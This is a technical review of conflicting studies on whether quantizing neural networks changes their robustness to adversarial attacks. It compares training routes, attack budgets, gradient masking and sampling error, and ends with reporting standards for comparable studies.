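| Study | Starting weights | Method | Robust optimisation | What was rounded | Attack and budget | Reported effect of fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | Random | QAT | None | Both, 1 bit | FGSM, 77/255 | More robust |
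| Lin and colleagues | Random | QAT | None | Activations, 1–5 bits | FGSM, 8/255 | Less robust |
| Bernhard and colleagues | Random | QAT | None | Weights or both, 1–4 bits | Five attacks, several at about 8/255 | No reliable protection |
| Sen and colleagues, single networks | Random | QAT | None | Both, up to 4 bits | FGSM, 77/255 | More robust |
| Xiao and colleagues | Normal | QAT | None | Both, 2–8 bits | FGSM and PGD at 0.5/255, AutoAttack | More robust |
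| Li and colleagues | Random | QAT | None | Activations or weights, down to 2 bits | PGD-20, 1/255 | More robust |
| Costa and Pinto | Normal | PTQ | None | Both, 8 bits | Ten attacks | More robust |
| Neshaei and colleagues | Normal | PTQ | None | Both, 8 bits | Three word-swapping attacks | More robust |
| Lin and colleagues | Random | QAT | Lipschitz penalty, during | Activations, 1–5 bits | FGSM, 8/255 | Slightly more robust |
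| Song and colleagues | Robust | PTQ | Adversarial training, before | Weights, 3 bits | PGD | Much less robust |
| Li and colleagues | Robust | PTQ | Adversarial training, before | Both, 4–8 bits | PGD, 8/255 | Less robust, according to their summary |
| Li and colleagues | Random | QAT | Adversarial training, during | Both, 4–8 bits | PGD, 8/255 | Less robust |

### What robust optimisation explains

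Two studies could reach opposite conclusions about whether quantized networks resist attack simply because one tested a hardened network and the other an ordinary one. In Li and colleagues' experiments with perturbations of up to 8/255, networks produced by PTQ from robust weights, adversarial QAT or distillation from a robust teacher kept between 17% and 50% accuracy under PGD, while those produced by every other route kept 0.13% or less. Changing the bit-width never moved a network from one group to the other.

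Robust optimisation can also reverse the apparent effect of quantization. In Lin and colleagues' FGSM experiments, quantized networks did worse than full-precision ones without the Lipschitz penalty, but slightly better with the strongest penalty. Little else changed, so this is good evidence that the penalty caused the reversal. But the penalised network still failed under PGD, which takes multiple gradient steps, so the reversal is in how often a single step succeeds.

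This explanation doesn't account for disagreements between studies that took the same route. Eight rows of the table involve no robust optimisation, and they include gains, losses and no reliable effect. Results also conflict for adversarially trained networks. Song et al. and Li et al. both applied PTQ to such networks, but one group saw robustness collapse and the other saw almost no change. The two studies used different bit-widths and grids but added robustness at the same stage.

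### Budget, attack strength and masking

The most informative comparison is between Lin and colleagues and Bernhard and colleagues, who got opposite results from nearly identical setups. Both trained quantized CIFAR-10 networks without robust optimisation and attacked them with FGSM at about 8/255. At 4 bits, accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% to 19.0% in Lin's study and rose from 12% to 18% in Bernhard's. Because the attack and budget match, neither can explain the disagreement.

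The weakness of the attack better explains the disagreement. The two full-precision networks' accuracies differ by 27 points under FGSM, but stronger attacks fool both networks on practically every image. Under SPSA, Bernhard and colleagues' networks score 0% at full precision and at 2, 3 and 4 bits, and only the 1-bit network keeps some accuracy.

The attack budget matters when it is small enough for an ordinary network to survive some attacks. Xiao and colleagues also used FGSM, at 0.5/255. Their ResNet18 scored 26.36% at full precision, and with the DoReFa method it scored 31.50% at 4 bits and 37.66% at 2 bits. These results aren't cleanly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, because the networks and images differ too. Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied the budget within one study. Their ordinary networks gained from fewer bits at 1/255 but scored practically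 zero at every bit-width at 8/255. Attacking the 2019 study's Wide ResNets at 0.5/255 would show whether those networks also gain from fewer bits.

Gradient masking explains some of the remaining gains, including those of Galloway and colleagues' binary network and Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network. Both networks were less accurate on transferred adversarial examples than under some direct attacks, which is a sign of masking. In the ImageNet benchmark, most of the gain under PGD disappears when only inputs classified correctly under every attack are counted.

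A few points of that gain remain at budgets of about half a pixel level, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily as the bit-width falls. ResNet18's worst-case accuracy was 1.30% at full precision, and with DoReFa it was 1.49% at 8 bits, 1.11% at 6 bits and 2.86% at 4 bits. For ordinary networks, the evidence supports a small benefit at very low bit-widths and very small budgets, and no substantial effect at 8/255 except in the 1-bit case.

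### Other meanings of robustness

Some studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues) tested both small adversarial attacks and changes in the software that decodes or resizes an image. Across 14 such software variations, the standard deviation of ResNet18's accuracy was 0.53 points at full precision and 1.83 points with 4-bit DoReFa. The same 4-bit network was harder to fool with small attacks than the full-precision one, so a study could find that quantization harms or helps robustness depending on which of the two it tested.

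*Securing LLMs in the Wild* lists bit flips, in which an attacker changes a stored weight in memory, among the dangers of quantization. Flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight can change its sign or alter it by half. In a 32-bit weight, flipping a bit in the fractional part usually changes very little, but flipping one in the exponent can make the weight enormous. Resistance to bit flips is not evidence of resistance to changed inputs.

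Recent papers on language models also give opposite accounts of the same rounding error. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, the adversarial perturbation and the rounding error reinforce each other at every layer. *Smaller = Weaker?* treats rounding as helpful noise that discourages a model from relying on fragile features. Neither account follows from rounding alone. The perturbation and the rounding error reinforce each other only when they point the same way, and rounding doesn't ensure that they do. Noise can discourage reliance on fragile features only during training, so it can't explain a robustness gain in a model that is rounded afterward.

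### How large a difference has to be

Many of the disputed trends are small enough for chance to matter. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ attacked images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 47% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard error of 0.50 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.71 points if their errors are independent, so a gap has to exceed roughly 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

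The errors usually aren't independent, because both networks are tested on the same images. The standard error of the difference then depends on the share $d$ of images on which one network succeeds and the other fails, and for a small gap it is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ is 10%, the standard error is 0.32 points, less than half the earlier figure. Few studies report $d$, so the table uses the more cautious calculation.

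| Comparison | Difference in points | Test cases | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: 4-bit and full precision, FGSM | −20.3 | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Lin and colleagues: the same with the strongest penalty | +0.7 | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| Bernhard and colleagues: 3-bit and full precision, BIM | +4 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues: 4-bit PACT ResNet18, worst case | +2.7 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
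| Neshaei and colleagues: their smallest gain | +4.1 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues: harmful compliance of 4-bit Qwen3-4B, 300 requests | +4.3 | 300 | 3.1 |

Sampling error can't explain the fall under FGSM, the worst-case gain on ImageNet or even the smallest gain for text. The problems with the FGSM and text results lie in the attacks. Sampling error could easily explain the extra gain from adding 4-bit rounding to the Lipschitz penalty. It could also explain the 4-bit language model's higher compliance on that set of requests. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that noise makes their close results hard to interpret.

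The lead of quantized models in *Smaller = Weaker?* may also be due to chance. The quantized model won 51.59% of cases and the original won 42.86%, which would fit 65 wins and 54 losses in 126 comparisons. If there were 126 comparisons, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

Results also vary between training runs, which adds to the sampling error. The networks that Bernhard and colleagues trained scored 6% at 2 bits, 11% at 3 bits and 6% at 4 bits under BIM. There is no obvious reason for 3 bits to be special, so the difference may well come from the training run. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the 1.4-point threshold for two CIFAR-10 networks would rise to about 2 points. Run-to-run variation doesn't affect comparisons between PTQ versions of a single trained network, though another trained network might give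 a different result.

### Checking the summary against the results

Li and colleagues summarize their findings with one cell for each of eleven routes. In the four cells that cover budgets up to 2/255, they report that fewer bits bring more robustness. Their detailed figures support this for one of the four routes, vanilla QAT from random weights, with activations and weights rounded separately. For the other three, they give detailed figures only at 8/255, where accuracy is close to zero.

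The remaining seven cells cover budgets up to 8/255, and the paper's results allow a direct check. The table shows the difference in accuracy under PGD, in percentage points, from the full-precision network on the same route.

| Route | Summary's claim about fewer bits | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTQ, robust weights | Less robust | +0.15 | +1.31 | +1.41 |
| Adversarial QAT, random weights | Less robust | −0.04 | −0.35 | −1.00 |
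| Adversarial QAT, non-robust weights | More robust | −4.36 | −4.11 | +9.04 |
| Adversarial QAT, robust weights | Moderate bit-width best | +1.02 | +1.23 | +2.14 |
| Distillation, random weights | Less robust | −5.91 | −5.00 | −6.08 |
| Distillation, non-robust weights | Moderate bit-width best | −13.12 | −12.93 | −12.24 |
| Distillation, robust weights | Less robust | +0.29 | +0.63 | −2.77 |

Two of the claims contradict the results. Under PTQ from robust weights, accuracy rose slightly as bit-width fell, although the summary reports a decline. The rise is right at the 1.4-point threshold, so it is safest to conclude that robustness held steady. Under adversarial QAT from robust weights, the lowest bit-width did best, not a moderate one as claimed. That rise of 2.14 points exceeds sampling error, but each bit-width had its own training run, and modest variation between runs could produce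 a rise almost as large.

The decline under adversarial QAT from random weights is in the expected direction, but a one-point drop is too small to establish a real effect. The claimed gain when training starts from non-robust weights depends entirely on the 50.29% result, which is doubtful.

The distillation results support the summary best. Quantized networks that started from random weights clearly did worse than full precision, with the gap reaching 10.73 points at 3 bits. With robust starting weights, accuracy also fell by more than sampling error at 4 bits, but it didn't fall at 6 or 8 bits. With non-robust starting weights, a moderate bit-width was best only among the quantized networks. The full-precision network was 12 points ahead of all of them, and those with 4 to 8 bits differed by less than a point.

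All the figures in the table come from PGD, so gradient masking could affect them. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack as a black-box check when they tested quantization without robust optimisation. Xiao and colleagues class AutoAttack as white-box, which is correct for three of its four attacks. Only the fourth, Square Attack, is black-box and can provide an independent check, and its result would need to be reported separately.

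### How the paper reads earlier work

In their introduction, Li and colleagues sort five earlier studies into two opposing camps, but most of these placements don't match what the studies found. They cite Sen and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and the 2021 work on integer-only certificates by Lin, Lou and colleagues as finding that robustness deteriorates with fewer bits. They place Fu and colleagues and the 2019 study by Lin, Gan and Han in the opposing camp.

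- Sen and colleagues built their ensemble on the observation that quantized networks are often much more robust. The price they describe is lower accuracy on clean images.
- Xiao and colleagues state in their abstract that quantized networks have higher adversarial robustness than full-precision ones. The decline they report concerns corrupted images and differences in software.
- Lin, Lou and colleagues found certified accuracy at 8 bits close to that at full precision, with small losses in a few cases.
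- Fu and colleagues did report a gain, but it came from switching between precisions at random. When they trained and attacked a network at the same low precision, its robust accuracy fell.
- Lin, Gan and Han found that ordinary quantized networks were easier to fool. Li and colleagues describe this correctly in their section on related work, so the introduction may refer to the networks with the Lipschitz penalty.

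With these placements corrected, the dispute is more one-sided than the introduction suggests. Most studies of ordinary networks report that quantization improves robustness or has no reliable effect. The main report of harm relies on FGSM attacks at a perturbation budget where the full-precision network already had almost no robustness. Among hardened networks, the clearest harm is the collapse at 3 bits, which a better quantization grid largely prevented.

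### What a comparable study needs to report

A bit-width and an accuracy under attack aren't enough to place a result among the others. A comparable study also needs to report:

- **The full training history.** This includes the starting weights and the data, objective and length of every later training step. Fine-tuning on clean images can remove nearly all of a network's robustness.
- **A matching full-precision control.** The control should go through the same extra training without rounding, so that readers can separate the effect of training from that of precision.
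- **Exactly which numbers it rounds.** The grid and the layers left at full precision matter as well as the bit-width. The 8-bit BERT takes up 41.5% of the original's space instead of 25%, which implies that about 22% of its numbers stayed at 32 bits. They are probably the embeddings, the vectors that represent words.
- **Several budgets.** At least one should leave the full-precision network well above zero and well below its clean accuracy. Otherwise the test can't detect a change in one direction or the other.
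- **The network that the attacker used.** Examples crafted on the original and examples crafted on the quantized network test different things. For a direct attack, the study should also state how gradients pass through the rounding.
- **A separate score for each attack.** These should include a gradient-free attack and one adapted to the quantizer, because a single combined score hides signs of masking.
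- **Clean accuracy and the uncertainty of each comparison.** Readers need the number of test images, the results of several training runs, and a count of the images on which one network succeeds and the other fails.
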